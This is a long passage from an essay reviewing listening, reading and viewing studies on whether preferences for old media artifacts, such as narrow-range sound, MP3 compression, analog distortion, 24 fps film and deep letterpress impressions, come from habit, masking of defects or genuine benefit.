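Le Bel, an audio engineer, listed three possible reasons why listeners preferred narrow sound. Real voices and instruments might have more treble than people like. Radio listening might have conditioned people to expect less treble. Or the reproducing equipment might distort the sound, and cutting the treble might make the distortion less unpleasant. He thought Olson's live test had ruled out the first two, which left distortion.

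A filter can hide distortion from an imperfect loudspeaker, which adds frequencies that were not in the music. When such a loudspeaker plays notes at 7,000 and 8,000 Hz, it may also produce a faint tone at their difference, 1,000 Hz, in the middle of the melody. A filter that removes everything above 5,000 Hz keeps both notes from reaching the loudspeaker, which prevents the false tone but also removes some real treble. Chinn and Eisenberg measured very little distortion in their electronics, but they could not measure it in the loudspeaker and relied on trained listeners, who heard none.

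This account makes sense of the musicians' votes. They rejected wide-range music 73 to 5 but slightly favored wide-range speech, and Le Bel inferred that something in the reproduction of music repelled them. People who know how a violin sounds may be the first to notice when a loudspeaker distorts it. If so, the musicians disliked wide-range music because they cared about accurate sound, even though they voted against the more accurate system.

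Other defects could have had a similar effect. Le Bel suspected that studios placed their microphones to emphasize the upper middle frequencies, so that a $19.95 radio would sound as human as possible. The same broadcast could sound too bright on a wide-range system. If Le Bel was right, engineers had built a correction for the old equipment's limits into the recordings, and people heard it even on better equipment that didn't need it.

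Volume also matters because the ear hears bass poorly at low volume, as Stuntz (1951) noted in *The Effect of Sound Intensity Level on Judgment of "Tonal Range" and "Volume Level"*. Raising a 125 Hz tone from 50 to 75 decibels makes it sound more than 90 times as loud. Olson's orchestra played at about 75 decibels, but Chinn and Eisenberg compared tonal ranges at 60, where listeners hear less of the bass that would balance the treble. Stuntz also calculated that only nine of twenty combinations of range, volume and music in the CBS tests had produced reliable preferences.

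Volume probably doesn't fully explain the result. Chinn and Eisenberg also played the wide range at 70 decibels against the narrow range at 60, and their radio listeners still preferred the narrow range for classical music, by 56% to 28%. Chance is also a poor explanation for a split of 58 to 15 in a group of 105. The listeners had a real preference, even if the sounds they compared differed in more than frequency range.

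Olson's group at RCA later repeated the comparison with loudspeakers. Listeners again preferred the full range until the experimenters added slight distortion, as we would expect from masking. The right lesson from the CBS votes for a sound system designer in 1945 was to build a loudspeaker with less distortion. A designer who took the votes literally would have kept cutting the treble even after the distortion was gone.

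Masking doesn't rule out habit. Le Bel saw signs of learning in the FM owners, because 28% of them chose wide over narrow for classical music, compared with 15% of ordinary listeners. That increase came entirely from people who would otherwise have had no preference, since the share choosing narrow was nearly the same in both groups (59% of FM owners and 58% of the others). But people who bought FM radios may also have differed from other listeners before they bought them. Testing whether listening changes taste required an experiment that assigned people what to hear.

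### Thirteen sessions of wide or narrow sound

Kirk (1956), in *Learning, A Major Factor Influencing Preferences for High-Fidelity Reproducing Systems*, began with 210 students at Ohio State University, most of them 17 to 19 years old. He played them five records: a string quartet, a symphony orchestra, an organ, popular dance music and a man speaking. Filters gave each record four possible ranges:

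- 180 to 3,000 Hz
- 120 to 5,000 Hz
- 90 to 9,000 Hz
- 30 to 15,000 Hz

Each student compared all six pairings of the four ranges on each of five records, making 30 judgments. For each judgment, they heard one range, then the other, then the first again, and picked the version they found more pleasing. A student's score was the number of times they picked the wider range, so choosing at random would give about 15. On the whole, the students preferred restricted sound, as Chinn and Eisenberg's listeners had, although they liked a somewhat wider range than those listeners did. How much restriction they preferred depended on the record.

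Kirk then used these scores to match two experimental groups with two control groups. Both experimental groups attended thirteen sessions of recorded music over six and a half weeks. One group heard everything at the widest range, and the other heard everything at the narrowest. Each session lasted about 40 minutes, for a total of less than nine hours of listening. The control groups had no organized sessions. Afterwards everyone took the preference test again.

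Students who had listened to wide-range or narrow-range music had moved significantly toward the range they had been hearing, and each group chose that range more often than its controls did.

The most informative part of the result is that the two experimental groups moved in opposite directions. Both groups, unlike the control groups, had spent hours listening carefully to music and had come to know the room and the equipment, so these experiences alone cannot explain the opposite movements. The obvious difference between the two groups is the frequency range. Unlike cassette owners, the students did not choose what to play. Kirk picked the records, and both groups heard the same types of music.

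The students' preferences shifted most for test records that resembled what they had been hearing. Kirk had played organ music most often, then string quartets, then symphonies. This is what one would expect if people learn how a particular kind of recording should sound. If they do, the woman with her grandfather's cassette might want hiss behind an old man's voice but dislike it behind a new album.

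Kirk also tested whether the students could hear the difference in treble. He gave one group a short lecture on high fidelity, demonstrated the four ranges, and repeated the test, this time asking which version had the higher fidelity. They were right 89% of the time on four of the records and 71% on the symphony. Guessing would give 50%, so if students who could not tell guessed, they heard the difference in about 78% of the comparisons on the four records and 42% of those on the symphony. For most of the records, then, inability to hear the difference does not explain the preference for narrow sound. However, the lecture may have taught the students what to listen for, so the figures do not show how much they had noticed before it.

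Kirk warned against generalizing from his results, which came from college students, one reproducing system and five records that did not represent recorded music as a whole. He accepted that other factors might have influenced them. He also tested the students only once after the sessions, so the shift could have faded within a month of ordinary radio listening. The students may have guessed what he expected after thirteen sessions of the same sound, although he had told them only that the experiment was about different sound systems.

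### Expectations for each source

Kirk explained the shift with what he called a *set*, an expectation about the character of sound from a particular source in a particular setting. Years of experience lead people to expect a restricted range from a phonograph and a full one in a concert hall. They dislike sound that noticeably departs from what they expect, but continued exposure to a new sound creates a new expectation.

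Under this hypothesis, Olson had not ruled out conditioning, contrary to Le Bel's claim, because his listeners could be accustomed to narrow sound from radios and still want full sound from an orchestra. The hypothesis is also a reply to Chinn and Eisenberg's argument from conversation, because hearing people talk across a table teaches listeners little about how a radio announcer should sound.

The hypothesis explains the results on musical training less convincingly. The 22 students who had studied music for eight to twelve years preferred the restricted range more often than those who had studied for less than a year. Kirk thought this was because musicians listen to more reproduced music than other people do, and so expect narrow sound more strongly. But he found no significant relation between the students' preferences and the record-playing equipment they reported in his questionnaire.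 If hours with a phonograph create the preference, students who had one at home should have shown it more. This doesn't refute Kirk, since all the students could have heard plenty of radio, but his explanation remains a guess.

Chinn and Eisenberg took the musicians' dislike of wide-range recordings as evidence that narrow sound is better, Le Bel took it as evidence of distortion, and Kirk attributed it to habit. A designer would keep the filter under the first interpretation, repair the equipment under the second, and give listeners time to adjust under the third.

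A loudspeaker without distortion can separate the last two explanations. If distortion is the cause, listeners should prefer the wide range as soon as they hear it clean, whereas if expectation is the cause, they should prefer the narrow range until they have had time to adjust. Olson's later listeners liked the full range from loudspeakers without weeks of practice, which favors distortion as the main reason for the original preference. Distortion alone cannot explain Kirk's result, however, because both of his groups took the final test on the same equipment. Even if the wide-range group had stopped noticing the equipment's faults, weeks or months of narrow sound must also have made the wide range less attractive to the other group. The best explanation of the evidence is that defects in the equipment pushed people toward the narrow range, and further listening then strengthened or weakened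 that preference.

### Learning to read unusual letters

Kirk measured only what people liked. With typefaces, researchers can also time how fast people read. If an unfamiliar design slows readers down, their dislike of it may have a practical basis.

The modern argument about familiar type goes back to the designer Zuzana Licko, who said in 1990 that "readers read best what they read most." She thought typefaces such as Times Roman were legible because people had used them so much, and that her own odd-looking designs might seem just as legible in 200 years. Some historical evidence supports her view. *You read best what you read most* (Nedeljković, Jovančić and Pušnik, 2020) recounts that in 1539 a Dutch printer complained of country people who could not read their own language in Roman type because they did not recognize the letters. Much later, Otto von Bismarck claimed to read German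 faster in Gothic type than in Roman, though his claim is hard to separate from politics, since many Germans regarded Gothic type as a national symbol.

Beier and Larson (2013), in *How does typeface familiarity affect reading performance and reader preference?*, tested two ideas of what familiarity is. One is that readers carry a mental prototype of each letter, so they find any typeface familiar if its letters have the usual shapes. The other, Licko's, is that familiarity comes from time spent with a particular typeface. Beier designed new typefaces in pairs, one with ordinary letters and one in which a few letters, such as "a", "n", "s" and "t", had unusual shapes. She and Larson had chosen the shapes in an earlier study so that the two versions differed in how strange they looked but not in how legible they were.

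Sixty adults took part, in two groups of thirty. Each person read a well-known typeface (Times or Helvetica), a new one with ordinary letters, and a new one with unusual letters. For each typeface, they spent two minutes going through short paragraphs and finding the word in each that made it nonsense, read stories for 20 minutes, and then repeated the two-minute test with new paragraphs. They also rated the typeface before and after the stories.

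Readers were faster after the 20 minutes, but this gives Licko less support than it seems to. In one group, people went from 5.78 to 6.52 paragraphs with the unusual typeface and from 6.12 to 6.80 with Times, which they had been reading for years. In the other group, people gained about half a paragraph with each of the two typefaces they read, an unusual one and Helvetica. If lifelong exposure made Times and Helvetica easy to read, another 20 minutes should have added almost nothing. Practice at finding the wrong word would explain the gains with both familiar and unusual typefaces. Beier and Larson suggest that readers may also make a quick visual adjustment to whatever typeface they are reading.

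The unusual letters did not reliably slow people down at any stage, but people disliked them. Readers rated whether they would enjoy reading the typeface in the future on a scale from −3 to 3. Median ratings for the familiar and ordinary-looking typefaces were between 1 and 2. Those for the unusual ones started at −2 in both groups and rose to 0 in one and −1 in the other. Statistical tests did not confirm that ratings of the unusual typefaces had risen more than those of the others, though the rise looks like the beginning of a change in taste. Thirty people and 20 minutes of exposure may have been too little to detect such a change. Kirk's students had about 26 times as much exposure.

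Nedeljković and colleagues thought that Beier and Larson had not made their letters strange enough. They designed Grid Sans, a new typeface with ordinary letter shapes, and Grid Sans Unicase, which mixes capital and small letter forms in a single alphabet. They divided 84 Slovenian speakers into three groups, one for each of these typefaces and one for the familiar Arial. An eye tracker recorded how long each person's eyes rested on a short passage before and after ten minutes of reading. The results cover 27 people in each group.

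| Typeface | Seconds before | Seconds after |
|---|---|---|
| Arial | 36.1 | 35.6 |
| Grid Sans | 33.7 | 32.9 |
| Grid Sans Unicase | 37.3 | 34.7 |

Only the readers of Grid Sans Unicase improved significantly. Nedeljković and colleagues conclude that both the usual letter shapes and exposure help people read. The evidence for exposure is stronger, though a significant change in only one group does not prove that the groups changed by different amounts. The evidence for the usual shapes is weak. Before the exposure, the Unicase readers were only about 1.2 seconds slower on average than the Arial readers, while readers within each group commonly differed by ten seconds. Afterward, the Unicase readers were slightly faster than the Arial readers. Any handicap from strange letters seems to shrink within minutes, far sooner than the 200 years Licko allowed.

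Nedeljković and colleagues did not ask whether people had come to like Grid Sans Unicase. Beier and Larson did ask about the typefaces they tested, and found that readers disliked some they could read about as well as the others. This is a reason not to treat a preference as evidence of a practical benefit. Beier and Larson conclude that letter shapes have changed so little because of readers' opinions, not because of how people read. Outside a laboratory, someone who dislikes a page can stop reading it and never get the exposure that might change their mind.

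The dislike can still matter, because a reader may care about how a page looks for its own sake, not just how quickly they can read it. But if someone defends a preference by saying that the familiar typeface is easier to read, researchers can test that claim. A similar test for sound would compare how many words people understand with and without the artifact.

### The taste for fidelity is learned too

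Daniel Martin, who chaired the engineering society's audio group, expected Kirk's paper to upset readers devoted to the full frequency range. In an editorial in the same issue, he reminded them that "although engineers are people, people are not necessarily engineers." He also pointed out that listeners could learn to prefer a wider range, but did not mention that listeners in the same experiment had learned to prefer a narrower one.

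Kirk's experiment does not support Martin's presentation of it, in which narrow sound is a habit and wide sound is what people like once they know better. The same number of sessions moved one group toward fidelity and the other away from it. A developer who dismisses a preference for narrow sound because exposure produced it would have to dismiss the wide-range group's preference for the same reason. The students' original tastes were no more neutral, since they had grown up with radios.

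Live sound may not be a neutral starting point, because hearing voices, footsteps and doors without a filter is also a form of exposure. Most of Olson's listeners preferred an unfiltered orchestra, but their taste for fidelity may be a habit formed by everyday sounds, just as the taste for narrow sound is a habit formed by radios. One could argue that the taste for fidelity deserves more respect because it does not depend on the limits of a machine, but that is a claim about which origins matter, and no listening test can establish it.

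An experiment could still test whether people come to favor one range when they know both equally well. Each student would spend six weeks with wide sound and six weeks with narrow sound, half of them in each order, and then choose. If they mostly preferred whichever range they had heard last, their choices would reflect recent habit. If most preferred the wide range regardless of the order, familiarity could not explain it, and there would be better reason to think they value wide sound. The loudspeaker would need to have little distortion, or distortion could affect their choices again. Kirk's students each had sessions with only one range, so his data cannot show which they would prefer after equal experience with both.

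Chinn and Eisenberg asked whether, if listeners ever shifted to wide-range sound, the cause would be greater pleasure or the prestige of the term "high fidelity". Kirk added a third possibility, that people would come to like wide-range sound because manufacturers had started selling it. Any of the three could explain a rise in sales or ratings after a new technology arrives.

Kirk's result also suggests how quickly an AI system that processes sound could start the feedback loop described earlier. Less than nine hours of listening changed his students' preferences, and someone who uses a speech-cleaning tool every day could exceed that in a few weeks. The tool's developers could compare users' ratings with ratings from people who had not used it, though those people would have habits formed by other equipment.

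Gerzon's argument for keeping master recordings also applies here. A developer can store the wide-range version and offer the filter as a setting. The argument holds even if the taste for fidelity comes from habit as much as the taste for old radios does.

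## Blind comparisons of old and new sound and film

Kirk decided what his students would hear for six and a half weeks. Few researchers can do that, so most comparisons of old and new media use people with whatever habits they already have. Listeners or viewers compare two versions of the same material, without knowing which is which, and pick the one they prefer. Some researchers ask about past exposure, and others ignore it.

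A *blind comparison* of this kind removes the influence of labels. Nobody can choose a version for its price, brand or age, or because it is called "high fidelity", the words that reversed the FM owners' choice at CBS. In a *double-blind* test, the experimenter doesn't know which version is playing either, and so can't give it away. Blinding also removes reluctance to switch, because neither version is already in place and choosing one takes no money or effort. It also removes any meaning that depends on knowing where a sound or picture came from.

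Blind comparisons don't remove the effects of habit, perceptual benefit or masking, because these act through the sound or picture itself. Someone who has listened to compressed music for ten years still has that habit in the laboratory. A blind test in which people prefer an old artifact therefore doesn't show why they prefer it. A preference against the artifact is more informative, because if people who grew up with it choose the version without it, habit was too weak to determine their choice, at least in that setting.

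### MP3 files and compact discs

A compact disc stores 44,100 16-bit measurements of the sound per second for each of two channels, or about 1,411 kilobits per second (kbps). An MP3 file at 128 kbps uses about an eleventh of that. The encoder saves space by discarding detail that listeners are unlikely to miss, but at low bit rates they sometimes notice the loss. This audible loss is a technical artifact in the same sense as tape hiss, since MP3 became popular when storage was limited and connections were slow.

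In a 2009 panel talk, Jonathan Berger, a professor of music at Stanford University, said that he tested incoming students every year and that their preference for MP3 rose each time. He thought they had come to like the "sizzle" that MP3 gives to music, a fault that was already familiar to them. Dale Dougherty, who sat on the same panel, described the talk in *Are iPods changing our perception of music?*.

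Gizmodo's *iPods and Young People Have Utterly Destroyed Music* printed an email in which Berger explained the method. He played students orchestral music, jazz and rock, randomly mixing uncompressed versions with versions compressed in several ways, including MP3 at 128, 160 and 192 kbps. He expected the students to prefer the uncompressed versions, but for rock they preferred the 128 kbps MP3, the most heavily compressed of the three MP3 bitrates. Over six years the preference for MP3 grew, especially for music with cymbal crashes and brass hits.

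Berger's study would be good evidence of habituation to a digital artifact if anyone could examine it. Sean Olive, a researcher at the audio company Harman International, tried to. His *Some New Evidence That Generation Y May Prefer Accurate Sound Reproduction* (2010) calls the study unpublished, and he adds in a comment that Berger did not answer his emails. The study's length is also uncertain, since Stereophile's *Just Shoot Me* gives eight years instead of six. None of these accounts reports how many students took part or what share chose MP3.

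Olive raised another explanation in the forum thread *Kids Prefer Poor Quality MP3*. Encoders improved over those years, so later students may have heard better MP3s. In a choice between MP3 and CD, that improvement alone could raise the MP3 share only to about half, the share expected if nobody could hear a difference. A share well above half would mean that students actually preferred MP3.

Controlled tests have found the opposite. In *Subjective Evaluation of MP3 Compression for Different Musical Genres*, Pras, Zimmerman and colleagues (2009) had 13 trained listeners compare CD quality with MP3s at 96 to 320 kbps. The listeners preferred CD quality to MP3s at rates up to 192 kbps in every genre. But trained listeners are a poor test of Berger's claim, which was about the tastes of young people raised on MP3.

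Olive had 18 high school students, aged 15 to 18, compare 128 kbps MP3 and CD-quality versions of three pieces of music and a recording of applause over good loudspeakers. Software randomized the order. Each student made 12 choices, and the group chose CD quality in 145 of 216 trials, or 67%. In Olive (2012), 18 high school and 40 college students chose CD quality in 70% of trials. Those with more critical listening experience chose it more often.

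The 70% figure could mean that 70% of students preferred CD sound and 30% preferred MP3. Or perhaps everyone who heard a difference preferred CD, but students heard one in only 40% of trials and guessed in the other 60%, picking CD half the time. Individual students' choices help separate these possibilities. In the first study, seven of the 18 students chose CD at least nine times out of 12, when guessing alone would produce about one such student. Only one student chose MP3 more often than CD, by seven to five. These results fit guessing much better than they fit a group of students who preferred MP3.

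In *Teens May Not Be as Tin-Eared as We Previously Thought*, Van Buskirk points out that Harman makes loudspeakers and so has a stake in the result. In another part of the same session, 13 of the 18 students rated a $500 pair from Infinity, a Harman brand, above rivals costing up to $3,800. Olive also wrote openly about the chance to sell better equipment to young people. Harman's stake is a reason to want independent confirmation, and Pras and colleagues at McGill University provide some.

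Olive did not measure how much compressed music the students had heard. Teenagers in 2010 had probably heard a great deal, which suggests that any habit was weak. But Kirk's idea of a set, an expectation tied to a particular source, offers another explanation. The students may have expected MP3 sound from earbuds on a bus but not from large loudspeakers in a quiet room. The MP3 artifacts may also have differed between the two studies, since Olive had to guess which encoder settings Berger had used. Olive's more consistent listeners described the MP3s as duller than the CD versions, with a swirling sound on voices and strings, whereas Berger's students reportedly liked a sizzle.

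### What analog warmth consists of

People who prefer older recordings often call them "warm". *Analogue Warmth* (Robjohns, 2010) attributes this warmth to changes that analog equipment makes to a signal between the microphone and the finished record.

| Source | Effect on the sound |
|---|---|
| Magnetic tape | Softens loud, sudden treble sounds, narrows the range between quiet and loud, and adds distortion, mainly to low notes |
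| Tape machine | Varies slightly in speed, which adds faint extra tones and noise around each note |
| Transformers | Add distortion that is strongest in the bass |
| Valves (vacuum tubes) | Add distortion that increases gradually as the signal gets louder |
| Older microphones and loudspeakers | Often give less treble and fuller bass |

Some of these effects are tiny. A top-quality Studer tape machine kept its speed steady to within 0.04%, which would shift a 1,000 Hz tone by at most 0.4 Hz. Robjohns still thinks such variations contribute to warmth. He thinks warmth depends on a combination of effects, because software that imitates only one never quite convinces him. Engineers chose brighter microphones because they knew tape would soften the sound, so a digital system that faithfully records the same microphone may sound harsh.

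Robjohns gives two reasons for liking the result. The first is habit, since the imperfections belong to records that "we all grew up with". The second would be a perceptual benefit, since he believes that some kinds of distortion are pleasant and improve the music. Blind tests can at least check whether people like the distortion when they don't know it is there.

The distortion in question is mostly *harmonic distortion*, in which equipment adds multiples of the frequencies it receives. Suppose an amplifier should pass a signal x unchanged but produces

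y = x + ax²

where a is small. If x is a pure tone cos(2πft), then x² equals ½ + ½cos(2π(2f)t). The amplifier has added a tone at twice the original frequency, one octave higher, with amplitude a/2. A note at 440 Hz gains a faint companion at 880 Hz, which blends in easily.

Music contains many tones at once, which together produce false tones like the one in the earlier loudspeaker example. For two tones f and g of equal strength, the squared term adds tones at f + g and f − g, each with amplitude a, an effect called *intermodulation*. The notes A and B, at 440 and 494 Hz, produce extra tones at 934 and 54 Hz that belong to neither note. N equal tones produce N harmonics and N(N − 1) intermodulation tones, each with four times the power of a harmonic. Intermodulation therefore has 4(N − 1) times the total power of the harmonics, or 116 times for 30 tones.

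An article on distortion in Stereophile uses British Post Office research published in 1945 to argue against the idea that harmonic distortion sounds pleasant because harmonics are consonant. In real music, most of the distortion an amplifier adds is not consonant. The article calls the evidence for pleasant distortion anecdotal, but makes an exception for the electric guitar. The amplifier's distortion is part of that instrument, so a guitarist can value it without wanting it from a home stereo, which would also distort the violins.

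### An amateur test of added distortion

Comparing a valve amplifier with a transistor amplifier can't isolate the effect of distortion, because the two differ in many other ways. The *Stereophile* article recommends adding the distortion with software and keeping everything else the same. A blogger did this in an amateur online test, described in *BLIND TEST RESULTS Part III* (Archimago, 2020). Volunteers around the world used their own equipment to play four pieces of music, each in versions with about 0.0000002%, 0.02%, 0.3% and 3.2% harmonic distortion, and ranked the versions from best to worst.

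They tended to rank the less distorted versions higher. Five people ranked all four from cleanest to most distorted. At least three ranked them in the reverse order, and one of these wrote that the two most distorted versions had more space and depth. Someone choosing at random would produce any given order one time in 24, so none of these people has shown a reliable taste in either direction. One volunteer's ranking changed when he repeated the test. He ranked the cleanest version first on loudspeakers, where he called the 0.3% version "horrible", but last on headphones.

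The volunteers also knew that the test was about distortion, and this affected at least one ranking. Although the labels were hidden, one listener who was attracted to the "liveliness" of the 0.02% version decided that distortion must be the cause and ranked it lower. A better test would not mention distortion and would have each person repeat the same comparison many times. It would also need to add tape compression and speed variation, because if Robjohns is right that warmth comes from a combination of effects, harmonic distortion alone does not produce the sound people say they love.

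### Why films run at 24 frames per second

Cinema's frame rate is also a product of old equipment. *Evidence that Viewers Prefer Higher Frame Rate Film* (Wilcox, Allison and colleagues, 2015) explains that the industry settled on 24 frames per second (fps) in the 1920s, when sound arrived. A soundtrack needs a precise, steady film speed to stay in sync with the picture. At 24 fps most movement looks continuous but the light flickers, so projectors flash each frame two or three times, which reduces the flicker without using more film. A higher frame rate would have made every reel longer and more expensive.

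The low rate affects how movement looks. If an actor crosses a ten-metre-wide screen in two seconds, the image jumps about 21 cm between frames at 24 fps and about 8 cm at 60 fps. The actor also blurs, because cameras running at 24 fps usually expose each frame for about 1/48 of a second, half the time available. Jumps and blur are a large part of what people call the film look. Some viewers find higher rates unpleasantly smooth, like cheap television, hence the term *soap opera effect*.

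Digital cameras and projectors have removed the old reason for 24 fps. Wilcox and colleagues filmed three scenes in 3D at 24, 48 and 60 fps: a woman sitting down at a picnic table, a woman walking a bicycle behind a fence, and a martial artist performing a sword routine. Two groups of students, 26 and 25 people, watched 22 pairs of ten-second clips on a large screen in a studio. They rated which clip they preferred overall and for realism, smoothness, clarity and depth.

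The students preferred 48 and 60 fps to 24 on all five measures. Going from 48 to 60 made little difference to the bicycle scene but improved the sword routine, which had faster movement. The preference was weakest for depth, so the benefit probably did not come mainly from the 3D effect.

The students had grown up with video games and high-definition video, and Wilcox and colleagues suggest that they may have preferred a realistic picture because they were used to it. If so, their preference for 60 fps would be as much a habit as a preference for 24. To examine this, Allison, Wilcox and colleagues (2016), in *Expert Viewers' Preferences for Higher Frame Rate 3D Film*, repeated the test with 56 film and display professionals who had spent their careers with the film look. Their average age was 47.5. The team analyzed responses from 40 of them, after excluding those who missed answers or failed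 a test of depth vision. The professionals also preferred 48 and 60 fps.

This counts against the simple account that more years of exposure to 24 fps produce a stronger liking for it. It is not decisive, because professionals learn to look for technical faults, and the questionnaire directed their attention to these by having them rate smoothness and blur in every pair along with their overall preference. Allison and colleagues accept that this may have given technical qualities more weight than they would have in a cinema. Christie Digital, which makes cinema projectors and so has a commercial interest in the results, supplied equipment for both studies and employed one of the researchers.

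### Flat screens, cinemagoers and fake swords

In *The Effect of Movie Frame Rate on Viewer Preference*, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2021) showed 30 students at the University of British Columbia 20 clips from real films on an ordinary flat monitor. Each 30-second clip appeared in its original 24 fps side by side with a 60 fps version. Across 600 choices, the students showed no significant preference for either rate.

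Many of the students could not see the difference between the frame rates. When Pazhoohi and Kingstone later asked them which of two versions was smoother, they answered "the same" in 66 of 116 trials. The 17 students who could tell the rates apart preferred the 24 fps version, by 189 choices to 151 (56%). This is a small majority in a small group that the researchers selected afterwards, but it is the opposite of what the 3D studies found.

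Wilcox and colleagues filmed at the higher rate, whereas Pazhoohi and Kingstone made their 60 fps versions with software that generates new frames between the existing ones, as many televisions do. Such software makes mistakes around moving edges, and the 17 students may have disliked those mistakes more than the frame rate. On the other hand, a monitor that refreshes 60 times a second cannot divide its time evenly among 24 frames, which makes 24 fps less steady than it is in a cinema and would push votes toward 60 fps.

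An eye tracker recorded where the students looked while they judged smoothness. The 17 who had preferred 24 fps when asked looked more often at the 60 fps version, with about 32 fixations against 27. A video service that treated looking as a sign of liking would have wrongly concluded that they preferred 60 fps.

Neither group of researchers had measured how often people went to the cinema. Rosenthal and Li (2025), in *Framerate sensitivity and cinemagoing explain the soap opera effect of films*, did so in a preregistered study of 270 undergraduates in Singapore. They started from the mere-exposure effect, which implies that regular cinemagoers should like 24 fps because they have seen it so often. They also measured each person's sensitivity to frame rate, since a habit can hardly affect someone who does not see the difference.

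Among students who were sensitive to frame rate, frequent cinemagoers preferred the standard rate in one scene and the high rate in another. If only exposure mattered, they would have preferred the standard rate in both. Rosenthal and Li suggest that differences in camera movement and brightness between the scenes may explain this. Perhaps cinemagoers have learned where 24 fps works well and where it only makes a fast shot judder, much as repeated viewing of Kinkade's paintings seemed to reveal quality as well as create familiarity. But the students chose how often to go to the cinema, and people who care about how films look may go more often.

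Masking could explain part of the soap opera effect. Allison, Fuji and Wilcox (2021) found that viewers see more detail in moving fabric at higher frame rates, especially between 24 and 48 fps, and argue that this could lead viewers to either like or dislike those rates. The added detail makes a real coat look better but makes a cheap costume look fake. Wilcox and colleagues had filmed on location, with hardly any set dressing and no masks or elaborate make-up, so their clips contained little that would look fake in more detail. If a viewer prefers 24 fps for a fantasy film because it masks flaws, better props should end the preference, much as a better loudspeaker ended the preference for narrow sound.

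### Short clips and whole works

Peter Jackson's *The Hobbit: An Unexpected Journey* (2012) was shown to the public at 48 fps, and TechRadar's *Why Avatar 2's unique high frame rate is the future of cinema* recalls that it was poorly received. This was not a blind comparison, since many viewers had read about the frame rate, and the film's many costumes and sets may also have affected their reaction. Still, the contrast with the clip tests raises the possibility that people prefer different frame rates for ten-second clips and three-hour films.

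People asked to compare clips look for differences, whereas people watching a film follow the story and may never notice the frame rate, or may find it intrusive for reasons absent from the clips. *Emulating Displays with Continuously Varying Frame Rates* reports that commentators describe 24 fps as "other-worldly". If a low frame rate helps people to accept an invented world, that benefit won't appear in a clip of a woman walking a bicycle. A viewer who dislikes 48 fps in the first scene of a film might also, like Kirk's students, get used to it by the last.

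*As Film Goes Byte* (Loertscher, Weibel and colleagues, 2016) compared clips with complete short films, using photographic film as the old technology and the digital camera as the new one. In a pilot, 100 students watched film and digital versions of four sequences, each 15 to 30 seconds long, without knowing what the difference was. They significantly preferred photographic film in three of the four.

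For the main study, film school students made three short films, each five to nine minutes long. A half-silvered mirror let a film camera and a digital camera record the same performance through matching lenses. The team made a third version by adding artificial grain and a slight shake to the digital one. Of the 356 viewers in cinemas in Zurich and Bamberg, 310 saw digital projections of all three stories, each in a different version. The version made no significant difference to their enjoyment, emotions or absorption in the story, and older viewers did not favor photographic film any more than younger ones did. Viewers of the digital version did remember slightly more background details, 1.86 out of three against 1.67.

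Loertscher and colleagues suggest that a story overrides the small differences people notice in clips, but their data support another explanation equally well. The same audiences also compared six pairs of short scenes and showed no preference there either, choosing film 2.91 times on average and digital 2.81 times. The main study used a better digital camera than the pilot, with a wider range between dark and bright. The earlier preference for film may therefore have been a reaction to faults in early digital cameras that engineers later removed.

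The type of projection affected viewers more than the type of camera. Another 46 viewers saw the films from a mechanical projector, which makes the image flicker and shake slightly. They reported stronger negative emotions, such as sadness and tension, for all three films, more empathy for two, and more involvement in one. These could be real benefits of an old artifact, but Loertscher and colleagues suggest that the flicker may have reminded people of going to the cinema. Only one small group saw the mechanical projection, so something about that audience or screening could also have caused the difference.

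Preference learning often relies on short comparisons too, as in the robot clips of Christiano and colleagues. With a film or a record, short comparisons could mislead in either direction. Listeners might miss a fault in a 20-second loop that would tire them over a whole album, or they might notice a fault when two loops alternate that they wouldn't notice when hearing one version alone. Olive's students heard short loops of music, so we can't tell from their votes which happens with MP3. To find out, a researcher could give people each version of an album for a month, without telling them what had changed, and then ask which they wanted to keep.

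## What buyers and printers chose after the old limits were gone

People who buy a record or order printed invitations spend their own money and live with the result, so their choices may reflect tastes that a short laboratory comparison of two clips misses. Purchases are most informative when a cheaper or technically better alternative exists, because buyers then have no practical need to accept an old technology's defects. However, researchers do not control what buyers know, what else comes with the product, or who decides to buy it.

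### The dent in letterpress printing

A letterpress pushes inked, raised type against paper. Too little pressure leaves the ink patchy, and too much dents the paper. In *Letterpress*, Catherine Dixon, who teaches typography at Central Saint Martins in London, writes that trade printers aimed for a "kiss" impression, so light that a fingertip could not detect it. Today's clients regularly insist on a deep dent, which they regard as an essential part of the traditional process.

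Working printers describe the same reversal. In *Deep Impression*, a discussion on the Briar Press forum, one printer recalls learning that the best work left no indentation, and that embossing on the back of the sheet was especially bad. Another says that denting a commercial job was unimaginable because the manager would have been furious. Both now admire some of the deeply indented work that customers order, especially for wedding invitations.

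The old rule had practical reasons. According to Letterpress Commons, a website for printers, a dent shows through and makes the text on the other side harder to read, which matters in a book or newspaper. Heavy pressure also wears out metal type. Neither reason applies to most invitations. Their backs are blank, and since the late 1980s printers have been able to use photopolymer plates, plastic printing surfaces made from a computer file, which withstand heavy pressure.

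Costs may therefore explain the reversal as much as taste does. Trade printers avoided the dent, but they and their customers may not have found it ugly. We don't know what a customer in 1900 would have chosen for a one-sided card on thick, soft paper.

Today's letterpress clients are also an unusual group. Offset printing, which transfers ink from a flat plate using a rubber-covered cylinder, leaves no dent. One printer in the Briar Press discussion asks why anyone who wanted a kiss impression would use letterpress, since offset does it better, faster and more cheaply. If everyone who likes flat print goes elsewhere, nearly all the remaining letterpress clients will want a dent, even if they are only 2% of the people who order invitations. Their insistence on a dent shows that some people like it, but not how many.

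### Why habit is a poor explanation

Most people who order deep impressions today grew up with offset and laser printing, so the mere-exposure effect predicts that they will like flat pages. They can't have got used to deep dents by reading ordinary old books either, because the printers of those books tried not to make any. Dixon's students have used computers throughout their education, and letterpress is new to them.

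Reluctance to switch fails as an explanation for a similar reason, since flat print is already the default and the dent costs extra. Masking is also unlikely, because a dent can make printing faults worse. One of the Briar Press printers advises against deep impressions for text smaller than about 18 point because the text becomes less legible, although another gets sharp results at 6 point. That leaves two of the five explanations, a perceptual benefit and meaning.

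The perceptual benefit could come from touch or from the small shadows a dent casts. It may also depend on contrast with other printing, which a dent could not have provided when nearly every page came from a letterpress. Letterpress Commons quotes a modern manual by Cathie Ruggie Saunders and Martha Chiplis that recommends an impression just visible on the front of the sheet, because it distinguishes letterpress from flat lithographic and digital printing.

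The designer William Morris had a similar taste in the 1890s. He founded the Kelmscott Press in 1891 to make books by fifteenth-century methods, and told his bookbinders to skip a pressing that would have flattened the impression of the type. He was reacting against fast, cheap, flat industrial printing. In both periods, people came to like the dent when flat print was common. Two cases are not many, but contrast with flat print explains the timing, while habit does not. This explanation also implies that the taste could fade if deep impressions became common.

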